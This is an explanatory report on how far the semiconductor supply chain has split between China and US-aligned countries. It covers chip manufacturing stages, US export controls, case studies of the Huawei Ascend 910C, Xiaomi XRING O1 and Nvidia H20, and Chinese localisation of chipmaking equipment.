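# How far the semiconductor supply chain has split between China and the US-aligned countries, and why AI model weights may not follow

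## How an AI chip is made and how export rules reach it

The semiconductor supply chain is the network of companies that design computer chips, manufacture them, or supply the machines, materials and software for both. No country has the whole chain. American companies lead in design and many kinds of machinery, Taiwanese companies in manufacturing, South Korean companies in memory, and Japanese companies in chemicals and silicon, while one Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Since 2019 the US government has used export controls to keep the most advanced of these goods from China, and the Chinese government has spent heavily on domestic suppliers. As a result, the chain has been splitting in two. The US-aligned chain consists of firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and their partners, and the Chinese chain consists of firms under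 mainland Chinese ownership or direction.

Much of the dispute is over artificial intelligence. Companies train and run AI models on AI accelerators, which are processors designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of the file, a description of the model's structure and enough hardware can run the model. A machine for printing circuits weighs many tonnes and needs its maker's engineers to keep it working, but a file of weights can cross a border in minutes. Hardware may therefore split between the two sides without models splitting along the same line.

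### From design to server

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia first describe an accelerator's circuit in code. Electronic design automation (EDA) programs then turn that description into a layout of billions of transistors and check it for errors. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), a survey of the industry by Taiwan's representative in Singapore, attributes about 70 per cent of the EDA market to Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics, a US-based subsidiary of Germany's Siemens. The figure comes from a 2022 article.

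Nvidia and most of its rivals are "fabless", meaning that they design chips but own no factories to make them. American firms took about 92 per cent of the 2025 revenue of the ten largest fabless companies. That figure somewhat overstates the American share because the ranking omits HiSilicon, the design arm of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. HiSilicon's 2024 revenue of $4.8 billion would have placed it seventh. According to Tung, American companies had 69 per cent of the whole chip design industry in 2024, Taiwanese companies 17 per cent and Chinese companies 12 per cent.

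Those totals also include phone and television chips. To measure accelerators alone, the research group Epoch AI converts each product into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, by comparing peak speeds at 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five designers that account for most of the world's AI computing capacity: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that Nvidia accounts for more than 60 per cent of the total, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Nvidia may lose its lead to Google. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) forecasts that 4.65 million AI servers will ship in 2027 and that more than 40 per cent of them will use Google's own accelerator, the TPU, putting it ahead of Nvidia. Server shipments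 are a poor measure of computing power, however, and a shift from one American designer to another would not change the split between countries.

The finished layout goes to a mask shop, where an electron beam writes each layer of the circuit onto a separate plate, called a photomask, that serves as the layer's stencil. An advanced processor needs dozens of masks. TSMC, Samsung and Intel make their most advanced masks themselves. Independent suppliers include Photronics of the United States and two Japanese firms, Dai Nippon Printing and Tekscend.

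The masks then go to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. For nearly all American accelerators, the foundry is Taiwan's TSMC. It starts with a wafer, a disc of pure silicon 30 centimetres across, most likely from Shin-Etsu or Sumco of Japan or GlobalWafers of Taiwan. It then builds up the chip by putting the wafer through the same loop of steps many times.

First, a machine made by Applied Materials or Lam Research of the US, or Tokyo Electron of Japan, lays a thin film over the wafer. The foundry coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine prints the pattern by shining light through the mask. The Dutch company ASML is the leading seller of lithography machines and the only seller of those that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which reflects off the mask instead of passing through it. Four Japanese companies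 sell about three-quarters of high-end photoresist. Next, plasma or liquid chemicals etch away the film wherever the resist leaves it bare. In some rounds, an implanter also fires atoms of other elements into the silicon to change how it conducts. Inspection machines, chiefly from the American company KLA, measure the result, and the wafer goes back for its next film. The early rounds make the transistors and the later ones make the copper wiring between them, with a polish after each layer of wiring to keep the surface flat. The whole process takes around three months. Demand for AI chips filled TSMC's most advanced production lines in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

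Meanwhile, a memory company makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that will sit beside the processor. It grinds ordinary memory chips thin, runs vertical wires through them and stacks eight or more on a base chip, so that data can move over thousands of short connections at once. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists HBM sales for only three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the US. SK Hynix's share fell from 64 to 50 per cent in the year to mid-2026 as Samsung caught up. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred these figures from South Korean export statistics, so the order is uncertain.

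Packaging joins the processor to its memory. In TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the processor and memory stacks sit side by side on a slice of silicon with very fine wiring, which sits on a larger base. CoWoS has been scarce since 2023, and TrendForce, cited by Tung, expects the shortage to ease only slightly by 2027. Independent packaging firms take some of the overflow. Chinese companies have 28.5 per cent of the revenue of the ten largest such firms, a higher share than at any other stage described here. That figure excludes packaging that foundries do themselves, which includes most of the packaging of AI accelerators. Finally, companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, all Taiwanese, mount the packages on boards and build the servers.

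| Stage | Largest suppliers | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (US) 57%, Broadcom (US) 11%, Qualcomm (US) 11%, AMD (US) 10% | Revenue of the ten largest fabless firms, 2025; Tung |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML (Netherlands) 25.1%, Applied Materials (US) 19.4%, Lam Research (US) 15.2%, Tokyo Electron (Japan) 12.2%, KLA (US) 9.2%, Naura (China) 4.4% | Revenue of the ten largest makers, third quarter of 2025; Tung |
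| Foundry | TSMC (Taiwan) 72.5%, Samsung (South Korea) 5.9%, SMIC (China) 5.4% | Foundry revenue, second quarter of 2026; TrendForce |
| HBM | SK Hynix (South Korea) 50%, Samsung (South Korea) 33%, Micron (US) 18% | HBM revenue, second quarter of 2026, with rounding; Counterpoint Research |
| Independent packaging | ASE (Taiwan) 44.6%, Amkor (US) 15.2%, JCET (China) 12.0% | Revenue of the ten largest firms, 2024; Tung |

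### Process nodes

Foundries sell manufacturing in generations called process nodes: 28 nanometres (nm), 16, 7, 5, 3 and now 2. TSMC first earned revenue from its 2 nm node in the second quarter of 2026. The number once matched a real dimension of the transistor but is now only a label. On TSMC's first 7 nm process, for example, the finest wires repeat every 40 nm and the gates of neighbouring transistors are more than 50 nm apart. A smaller number still means more transistors in the same area and less electricity for each operation, so accelerators use the newest node or one close to it. Power controllers, display drivers and most car chips need only 28 nm or older nodes, which use machines that are cheaper and easier to buy.

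Much of this divide comes down to light. A lithography machine has a smallest half-pitch, meaning half the distance from one line to the next, that it can print in a single exposure:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) is a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and k₁ stands for everything else in the process and cannot go below 0.25. Immersion DUV machines, which pass deep ultraviolet light through a film of water, have a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35. In a single exposure, they can therefore print features no smaller than about 36 nm, or lines 72 nm apart. To make wires 40 nm apart, a factory with these machines has to print the layer in two or more exposures, a technique called multipatterning. Every extra exposure adds cost and another chance of misalignment. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so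 at an aperture of 0.33 the limit drops to about 10 nm.

American export rules generally treat a processor as advanced if it is made at 16 or 14 nm or below, which is roughly where foundries switched from flat transistors to ones with a raised fin.

### The American rules

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US export rules for goods, software and technical knowledge that have civilian uses and may have military ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports from the United States, shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country.

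Sellers can export some items under the EAR freely, but others need a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular sale. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. A licence requirement is not formally a ban, but BIS has announced that it will review applications to sell to many Chinese buyers with a presumption of denial.

The Entity List restricts exports according to who the buyer is. It is BIS's public register of foreign organisations and people whom the US government considers a risk to its security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply most of them with any item under the EAR, including items that other buyers could get without one.

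The EAR can reach a chip made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a product made abroad falls under the EAR if it meets two conditions. It must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment comes from such technology, and the buyer, destination or use must be one that the rule covers. BIS has written several versions of the rule with different second conditions, including versions for Huawei, advanced computing chips and chipmaking machines. Under an older test, a foreign product headed for China normally falls under the EAR when controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, and for a few products the threshold is zero.

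US citizens, permanent residents and companies also need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if no American goods are involved. When BIS introduced this rule in October 2022, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China until further notice.

### How Washington forbids a Taiwanese or Dutch sale

Suppose Huawei orders an accelerator from TSMC. The buyer is Chinese, the seller is Taiwanese, and the chip will never enter the United States.

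1. TSMC's plant runs on machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. That makes the chip a direct product of a plant that depends on American technology.
2. Huawei is on the Entity List, with a footnote that applies the foreign direct product rule to it. For a buyer that is not on the list, the chip's performance can satisfy the second condition instead.
3. The chip is now under the EAR, and TSMC needs a licence from BIS.
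4. BIS refuses, or TSMC expects a refusal and declines the order.
5. If TSMC shipped anyway, it would risk fines and prosecution, and BIS could bar American companies from selling it machines, spare parts and software.

The last threat is probably the strongest deterrent, because a foundry can pay a fine but could not keep an advanced plant running for long without American parts and service.

A buyer may hide behind another company, so BIS makes foundries and packaging firms presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless BIS has approved or authorised its designer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to a rule of 19 November 2026, explains that BIS has narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The rule mainly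 concerns Chinese customers' remote use of accelerators, but it also keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

American export rules could reach Dutch chipmaking machines, but in practice the US usually relies on diplomacy. ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources from its San Diego subsidiary, and chips from plants that use American equipment. In December 2024 BIS wrote a version of the foreign direct product rule that can cover a foreign chipmaking machine because it contains a single such chip. But BIS exempted about thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. With exempt countries, American officials usually press the government to withhold its own export licence, as the Dutch government has done. Washington could withdraw the exemption, which gives the pressure some weight, and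 members of Congress have proposed the MATCH Act to push allies whose equipment rules are looser. Still, the Dutch government decides whether to grant a Dutch licence, and a later government could decide differently.

### Control by ownership

The Entity List names organisations one at a time, so for a long time a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS tried to close this gap with the affiliates rule of 30 September 2025. Under the rule, as published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, Entity List restrictions automatically cover any company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed organisations combined.

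The ownership test adds together the stakes of listed companies. If one listed company owns 30 per cent of a firm and another owns 20, the firm falls under the restrictions although neither controls it. The restrictions also pass down a chain of owners. If a listed company owns half of firm B, and B owns half of firm C, B meets the test and its stake in C counts in full. C therefore meets the test too, even though the listed company's economic interest in C is only a quarter. A seller can no longer just search the list for a customer's name, and has to trace the customer's ownership up through each level.

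The rule was in force for six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce, and it is due to return automatically when the suspension ends. BIS estimated that the suspension would reduce licence applications by 245 over the year. This small number excludes sales that cautious companies would have dropped without applying.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the suspension of the affiliates rule through 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which took effect on 9 November 2026. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats this as part of the truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities for two months* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry also extended a suspension of its own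 export controls, citing the latest round of trade talks. As of early December 2026, the affiliates rule is law but has no effect. It will return in January unless BIS acts again, so companies that sell to China still have to prepare for it.

### From the first chip fund to the controls of 2024

- 2014: China's State Council publishes a plan for the chip industry, and the government sets up a national investment fund, the "Big Fund", with about 139 billion yuan in its first phase.
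- 2015: Beijing adopts Made in China 2025, an industrial plan. It aims for 70 per cent domestic supply of core components and materials by 2025, a target that observers usually apply to chips.
- 2019: BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List in May. Under American pressure, the Dutch government does not renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly the foundry SMIC.
- 2020: In May BIS applies the foreign direct product rule to chips of Huawei's own design, and in August it widens the rule to other companies' chips as well. TSMC stops supplying Huawei in September. SMIC joins the Entity List in December.
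- October 2022: BIS restricts sales to China of powerful accelerators and of machines for advanced factories, and limits what US persons may do there.
- October 2023: BIS redraws the limits on accelerators, after Nvidia had designed chips to fit just under them, and adds more machines and more countries.
- December 2024: BIS adds HBM, further machines and software, and 140 organisations on the Entity List.

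The export controls of 2019 and 2020 mainly targeted particular companies, but since October 2022 they have covered kinds of technology, regardless of which Chinese company is buying.

In 2022, BIS justified the controls by arguing that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous military systems. It also cited surveillance and other human rights abuses. Morrison Foerster describes a wider purpose, to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies for frontier AI models, including civilian ones. The two purposes are hard to separate in practice because the same accelerator can train a chatbot or simulate a warhead, and the seller cannot tell from the order which it will be used for.

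Beijing rejects the security argument. In October 2022 its Foreign Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to hold back Chinese companies and preserve US technological dominance. That December, China opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization. The US government answered that the organisation is not the place to settle national security questions.

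## What it means for the supply chain to split

People who describe the chip supply chain as splitting can mean several things. An American ban on selling a machine to China, a Chinese factory's switch to a local supplier and the arrival of a Chinese machine that does the same job all move the two sides apart, and any one of them can happen without the other two. Four questions about each stage of production help to keep them separate:

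1. Who could supply it? This depends on which companies can make the item well enough and in sufficient quantity.
2. Who may supply it? This depends on the law, and both the seller's government and the buyer's can have a say.
3. Who does supply it? This covers all actual purchases, including smuggled goods.
4. How long would production last if supply stopped? This depends on stocks, on how quickly the item wears out or runs out, and on how soon the buyer could find a substitute.

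Export rules, buying patterns and manufacturing ability change at very different speeds. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change export rules in a day. Buyers take months to move their orders, and engineers may need a decade to build a machine that only foreigners could build before. The two sides can also differ in how much they depend on each other. TSMC doesn't need Chinese lithography machines, but Chinese foundries badly want Dutch ones.

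A stage of the supply chain has split completely when each side has capable suppliers of its own, buys from them and could continue indefinitely without the other side. A ban alone does not create a complete split. If the buyer has no other supplier, the ban cuts the buyer off, and if smugglers evade it, trade continues.

### Decoupling, diversification, localisation and self-sufficiency

Decoupling means that two economies stop trading with each other, which may leave one side without any supplier.

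Diversification means buying from more companies or more places, so that one failure does not stop production. For example, Tom's Hardware's *The U.S. and China are engaged in a race over chip development* reports that TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona from $65 billion to $165 billion. American customers will depend less on factories in Taiwan, but they will still depend on TSMC, and the new plants do nothing to separate them from China.

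Localisation means shifting purchases to a country's own firms. The usual measure is the localisation share, the percentage of the country's purchases of an item that comes from those firms. Self-sufficiency is much harder to reach because the country must be able to make everything without foreign help, including the parts inside the machines. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that American controls do not stop companies such as Switzerland's VAT Group from shipping critical chambers for chipmaking machines to China. Buying a Chinese machine built around a Swiss chamber would raise the localisation share, but the machine's maker would still depend on a Swiss supplier.

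Governments often pursue several of these aims with the same money. TrendForce's *2026 Outlook* (2026) describes large subsidies for domestic chipmaking in the United States, the European Union, Japan and China, and an industry that now puts resilience ahead of efficiency. A new factory in Japan may improve resilience but leave the country far from self-sufficient.

### Averages and the weakest stage

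Suppose that a country's chip factories need four items and cannot work without any of them. Domestic firms supply 90 per cent of the first, 80 per cent of the second, 70 per cent of the third and none of the fourth. The average localisation share is 60 per cent, which sounds like good progress. Now suppose that all foreign suppliers stop selling. Once stocks run out, the scarcest item sets the limit:

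output = min(90%, 80%, 70%, 0%) = 0

The factories can make nothing. If domestic firms had raised their share of the first item from 90 to 100 per cent, the average would have risen to 62.5 per cent, but output would still be zero. If they had instead raised their share of the fourth item by ten points, the average would have risen by the same amount, and the factories could have continued a tenth of their production.

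The fourth item may be a chokepoint, meaning a stage with so few suppliers that they can stop a buyer's production by refusing to sell. A domestic share of zero doesn't by itself make an item a chokepoint, because if companies in twenty countries sold it, the buyer could probably still get it despite an embargo.

How soon factories stop after losing access to an item depends on what the item is. If they have nine months' supply of a chemical, and enough of everything else, they can run for nine months. If the item is a machine, the machines already installed can run for years as long as the factories can get spare parts and repairs, but nobody can equip a new production line.

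The calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that domestic suppliers cannot expand and that designers cannot do without the missing item. It can also be too optimistic, because a 70 per cent share is an average. If domestic firms sell only to factories making older chips, their share at the advanced factories could be zero. Published localisation figures for Chinese chipmaking equipment have the same weakness.

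### Huawei's Ascend 910C

The Ascend 910C was Huawei's leading accelerator in 2025. Huawei designed it around two large dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of HBM beside them. According to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart several samples, concluded that TSMC had made the dies, and found components from Samsung and SK Hynix, including an older generation of HBM.

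TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, so Huawei obtained the dies through other companies. Outside estimates of how many it obtained differ widely. TrendForce reports that industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the number was more than two million, enough for a million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues estimate more than 2.9 million and say the supply violated export controls.

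BIS announced its restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks to China in all, seven million of them in that gap, and that its Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. The delay therefore let Huawei acquire much of the stock that later reduced the ban's effect.

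A few samples cannot establish where every 910C came from. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, and Patel and colleagues expected memory to run short before dies. Both chains could therefore supply Huawei with dies, although SMIC had a high failure rate, but only the US-aligned chain could supply HBM in quantity. Legally, however, Huawei could buy freely from Chinese firms but not from TSMC.

Estimates of when the stocks would run out have moved later. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of that year. Epoch AI later calculated that the remaining Samsung stock, together with HBM smuggled in 2025, was enough for about 430,000 more 910Cs, and it models the stockpile as running out during 2026. Huawei's memory needs have also changed, since about half of the accelerators that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026 probably use a slower memory that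 Chinese firms can produce.

### Xiaomi's XRING O1

Xiaomi, a phone maker based in Beijing, launched the XRING O1 in 2025 as the main processor for a premium phone and tablet. Xiaomi's engineers built it largely from ready-made circuit designs, called cores, licensed from the British company Arm. TechInsights' *Xiaomi Xring O1 Forges a New Path in Flagship Silicon* (2025) lists ten Arm processor cores and a 16-core Arm graphics unit, along with a custom unit for neural networks, and identifies the manufacturing process as N3E, one of TSMC's 3 nm nodes.

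Xiaomi designed the chip, but it could not have designed this particular chip without Arm. Arm's first press release called it "Custom Silicon", and people online concluded that Arm had designed it to order. Xiaomi denied this, and Arm changed the release the same evening (TechNode, 2025). Raphael, in *Xiaomi's New Self-Developed Silicon Powered by Arm Marks a 15-year Alliance Milestone*, credits Xiaomi's team with the system-level design and the back-end design, which turns circuits into a layout that a foundry can manufacture. Raphael is an Arm executive writing about a customer, but his division of the work fits the list of parts.

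TSMC could legally make Xiaomi's phone processor because Xiaomi, unlike Huawei, was not on the Entity List in 2025, and a phone processor is far less powerful than a restricted accelerator. TSMC was still making Xiaomi's processors in August 2026, when Xiaomi unveiled a successor, the XRING O3. eWeek's *Xiaomi Launches Xring O3 Chip Reportedly Built on TSMC 3nm* (2026) and HotHardware both name TSMC as the manufacturer. HotHardware also reports that the deal covers a 6 nm chip for AI tasks and a 3 nm processor for self-driving cars.

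The rule of 19 November 2026 has put all of this in doubt. Until then, TSMC could establish that some Chinese designs fell outside the controls by checking their computing power and other features. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC can no longer rely on such checks for the Chinese customers affected, and that it has halted their orders at 16 nm and below unless they obtain US licences. These customers can generally still order 28 and 40 nm chips that need neither HBM nor advanced packaging. TSMC has also begun to examine customers' parent companies, major shareholders and shipping routes more closely, even when the order comes from a subsidiary in Europe or Japan.

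In its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. TSMC has not named the customers affected, but Xiaomi's 3 nm chips probably now need licences, because Xiaomi has its headquarters in China and the US list of approved designers includes no mainland Chinese firm.

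No Chinese foundry could take over the order. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90 per cent of the world's advanced chip manufacturing, and SMIC's best process in mass production fits roughly half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC's 3 nm process. Without TSMC, Xiaomi could sell XRING phones only until its finished chips ran out. It could still sell phones with processors from Qualcomm and MediaTek, which it also buys. A supply cut that ends production of a chip may therefore do little harm to the product it goes into.

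Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei also benefited from Xiaomi and Oppo, another Chinese phone maker, being able to use TSMC, because SMIC was under less pressure to make phone processors and had more capacity for Huawei's Ascend dies. If the new rule sends phone companies to SMIC with simpler designs, they will compete with Huawei for the same production lines.

### Nvidia's H20

The H20 was an American-designed chip with almost no connection to China except its customers. Nvidia created it to comply with US limits on accelerators, giving it more memory than the restricted H100 but much less computing speed. On the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said it was "designed specifically for the China market" and had no market elsewhere.

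In April 2025 the Trump administration barred Nvidia from selling the H20 in China anyway, formally by imposing a new licence requirement, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025). Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter and a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Unlike Samsung with its memory, Nvidia had no grace period, and Kress said the company had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had expected trouble and had already stockpiled billions of dollars' worth of H20s that year, according to KrASIA.

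Washington began issuing licences in July 2025, but Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia recorded no H20 revenue from China for the quarter that ended that month, partly because the licences came so late in the quarter. Beijing was also pressing China's large technology companies not to buy, which Patel and colleagues thought might be a tactic to win permission for a better chip. A sale therefore needs both an American licence and a Chinese buyer whose government will tolerate the purchase. Nvidia did sell some H20s outside China that quarter, so Kress overstated the case when she said there was no other market.

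Ending H20 sales affects Chinese companies differently from ending sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei needs more HBM for every accelerator it builds. A company that can no longer buy H20s can keep using the ones it has for years, but it cannot expand as quickly.

| Question | Ascend 910C | XRING O1 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could supply it? | Dies: both chains. HBM in quantity: US-aligned chain | US-aligned chain only, at 3 nm | US-aligned chain only |
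| Who may supply it? | Chinese chain | US-aligned chain; since November 2026 probably only with a US licence | US-aligned chain; since April 2025 only with a US licence |
| Who does supply it? | Chinese design; dies from TSMC and SMIC; South Korean memory | Chinese design with British cores; made by TSMC | US-aligned chain, for Chinese buyers |
| How long if supply stops? | Until foreign HBM runs out, in 2026 by Epoch AI's model | Until finished chips run out | No new chips, but installed ones keep working |

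### Two systems or one chain with restricted links

In a speech in Singapore in September 2025, Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said that the former French prime minister Dominique de Villepin had been right when he spoke in 2018 of a world with two systems (Wei 2025, *Two Systems May Emerge as Global Chip Supply Chain Fractures*). Wei described the American controls as part of a long series of Western export restrictions going back to COCOM, the committee through which the US and its allies limited sales to socialist countries after the Second World War.

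Wei's evidence that China can sustain its own system is mostly about growth. Chinese fabless companies' revenue rose from 252 billion yuan in 2018 to 646 billion in 2024, or about 17 per cent a year. China's share of the world's integrated circuits rose from under 1 per cent in 2004 to 14.5 per cent two decades later. Wei also argued that only China and the United States have a full semiconductor industry chain. That is true only in that both have some firms at every stage, since neither can make the most advanced chips without foreign machines.

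These figures reflect real progress, but they are weak evidence of independence. A fabless company's revenue counts as Chinese even if TSMC makes all its chips. Wei acknowledged that foreign suppliers still met about half of China's demand for chips.

Analysts outside China have made similar forecasts. Ray Wang of the research firm Futurum Group told Tom's Hardware that the supply chain could eventually split completely into two parallel ecosystems. In *Tech blocs of the new Cold War*, Yu (2026) sees the rivalry moving from chips to competing international AI ecosystems, with Washington pressing its allies to choose one. Professional contact between the two sides may also be declining. In *A Silicon Curtain Is Descending Across the Semiconductor World*, Cytera (2026) notes that the public programme of this year's ISSCC, a leading conference on chip design, listed no plenary speaker from a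 major Chinese chip or AI company. This is weak evidence, because the programme has only a few plenary places.

Cytera finds that trade in older kinds of chip continues, while work on the most advanced ones is increasingly confined to allies. He does not think the industry is heading for a clean break. American and Japanese firms still attend industry meetings in Shanghai. One of them is Lam Research, whose machines are subject to some of the strictest controls.

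The evidence for a single supply chain is that companies on the two sides still buy from each other. According to SemiAnalysis, SMIC and the Chinese memory maker CXMT have received tens of billions of dollars' worth of chipmaking tools and still import large quantities of single-source chemicals and materials. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, told Tom's Hardware that he sees more "bifurcation", but that China still relies on imported tools and materials, especially for high-end production.

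American chipmakers also depend on China. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that just over 5 per cent of their equipment and materials originates there. This average understates the dependence, because China has about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. In July 2025 the US government loosened its restrictions on the H20 chip, apparently in return for renewed Chinese exports of rare earths. Such a bargain is possible only when neither side is self-sufficient.

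García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, takes a position between the two camps. She thinks that governments can separate hardware supply chains, but that software crosses borders too easily for AI as a whole to split completely.

The evidence so far suggests that companies make chips through one supply chain with restricted links. The direction of law and investment fits two separate systems better, and the November 2026 rule is a step towards them because it closes a route that Chinese designers still relied on. Whether a second system becomes complete depends on China's weakest stages of the supply chain, however fast its strong ones grow.

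William Matthews of Chatham House, a London think tank, expects the separation to reinforce itself, because as Chinese suppliers improve, Washington restricts more and Chinese buyers have more reason to buy domestically. The H20 bargain shows that the process can also reverse temporarily when one side needs something badly enough.

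## Chipmaking equipment

Chinese chip factories can now buy most kinds of machine from Chinese companies. The exception is lithography, where ASML is still almost the only supplier of machines that can print fine circuits. Until that changes, China cannot equip new production lines for advanced chips without imported machines.

### What the machines do

Deposition machines add films of material to the wafer, sometimes only a few atoms thick. In physical vapour deposition, the machine knocks atoms off a block of metal and they settle on the wafer. In chemical vapour deposition, gases react on the wafer's surface to form the film. Atomic layer deposition is slower and more exact. It builds the film one layer of atoms at a time, which helps cover the steep sides of modern transistors evenly.

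Etching machines remove material. Liquid chemicals etch sideways as well as down, but dry etching, which uses plasma, can cut deep trenches with straight sides, so advanced chips depend on it more. Polishing machines flatten the wafer dozens of times during production, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Metrology machines measure film thickness, line width and the alignment of layers without altering the wafer. Chipmaking takes hundreds of steps, and engineers need these measurements to find which step went wrong and correct it.

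Engineers call modern lithography machines scanners because they sweep a strip of light across the mask while the wafer moves in step below. A machine called a track stands beside each scanner. It coats the wafer with photoresist, bakes it and develops the pattern after exposure. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* (2025) puts lithography at nearly a quarter of global spending on chipmaking equipment.

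### Why lithography is the hardest to replace

The first difficulty in building a scanner is the light source. An immersion scanner needs a laser that produces 193 nm light from argon fluoride gas. ASML's subsidiary Cymer, Japan's Gigaphoton and the American company Coherent have more than 80 per cent of the market for these lasers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Beijing RSLaser has a prototype, but it is meant for scanners of the 90 and 65 nm generations. EUV light is even harder to produce and direct. ASML's source fires a powerful laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second, turning each into a plasma that emits EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors.

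The German company Zeiss makes those mirrors and the lenses for ASML's immersion scanners. ASML's newest EUV machine sells for about $350 million, and its optical system has around 65,000 parts and takes a year to build.

Each layer of the circuit also has to line up with the one before it. Engineers call the alignment error overlay. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, ASML's best immersion scanners have an overlay of 2.5 nm and can expose 330 wafers an hour, or one about every eleven seconds. The stage that carries the wafer therefore has to accelerate hard and still stop almost exactly in place. In ASML's newest EUV machine, the stage checks and adjusts its position 20,000 times a second. Overlay matters even more when a layer needs multipatterning.

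No single company knows how to do all of this. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 study by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, counts 5,100 ASML suppliers and more than 100,000 components in each EUV machine. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that the people who work on the light source mostly don't know how the optics work. A Chinese rival cannot simply order the same parts, because ASML owns Cymer and 24.9 per cent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics, and its contracts forbid core suppliers to sell EUV components to other firms.

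Scanners improve little until chipmakers use them in production, so a new supplier also needs a chipmaker willing to try its machines. ASML developed EUV together with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, which invested in the company and ran test wafers for years. Chinese chipmakers have had little reason to do the same for a domestic supplier while they could get ASML's machines, which are faster and waste fewer wafers. One Chinese executive told Nikkei Asia about a customer that had kept a Chinese scanner in its factory for a year without getting it to work properly.

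### How much Chinese factories buy at home

Chinese firms supplied 35 per cent of the equipment that Chinese chip factories bought in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier and above the government's target of 30 per cent. Tom's Hardware reports these figures from China's semiconductor industry association. The table also includes CSET's estimates of what Chinese firms sell worldwide.

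| Type of machine | Localisation share in China, 2025 | Chinese firms' share of world sales, 2024 | Leading country, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Over 40% | 11% (dry etching) | United States, 59% (dry etching) |
| Deposition | Over 40% | 7% | United States, 61% |
| Metrology | 25% | – | – |
| Lithography | 18% | 4% of i-line machines, an old type | Netherlands, 79% |

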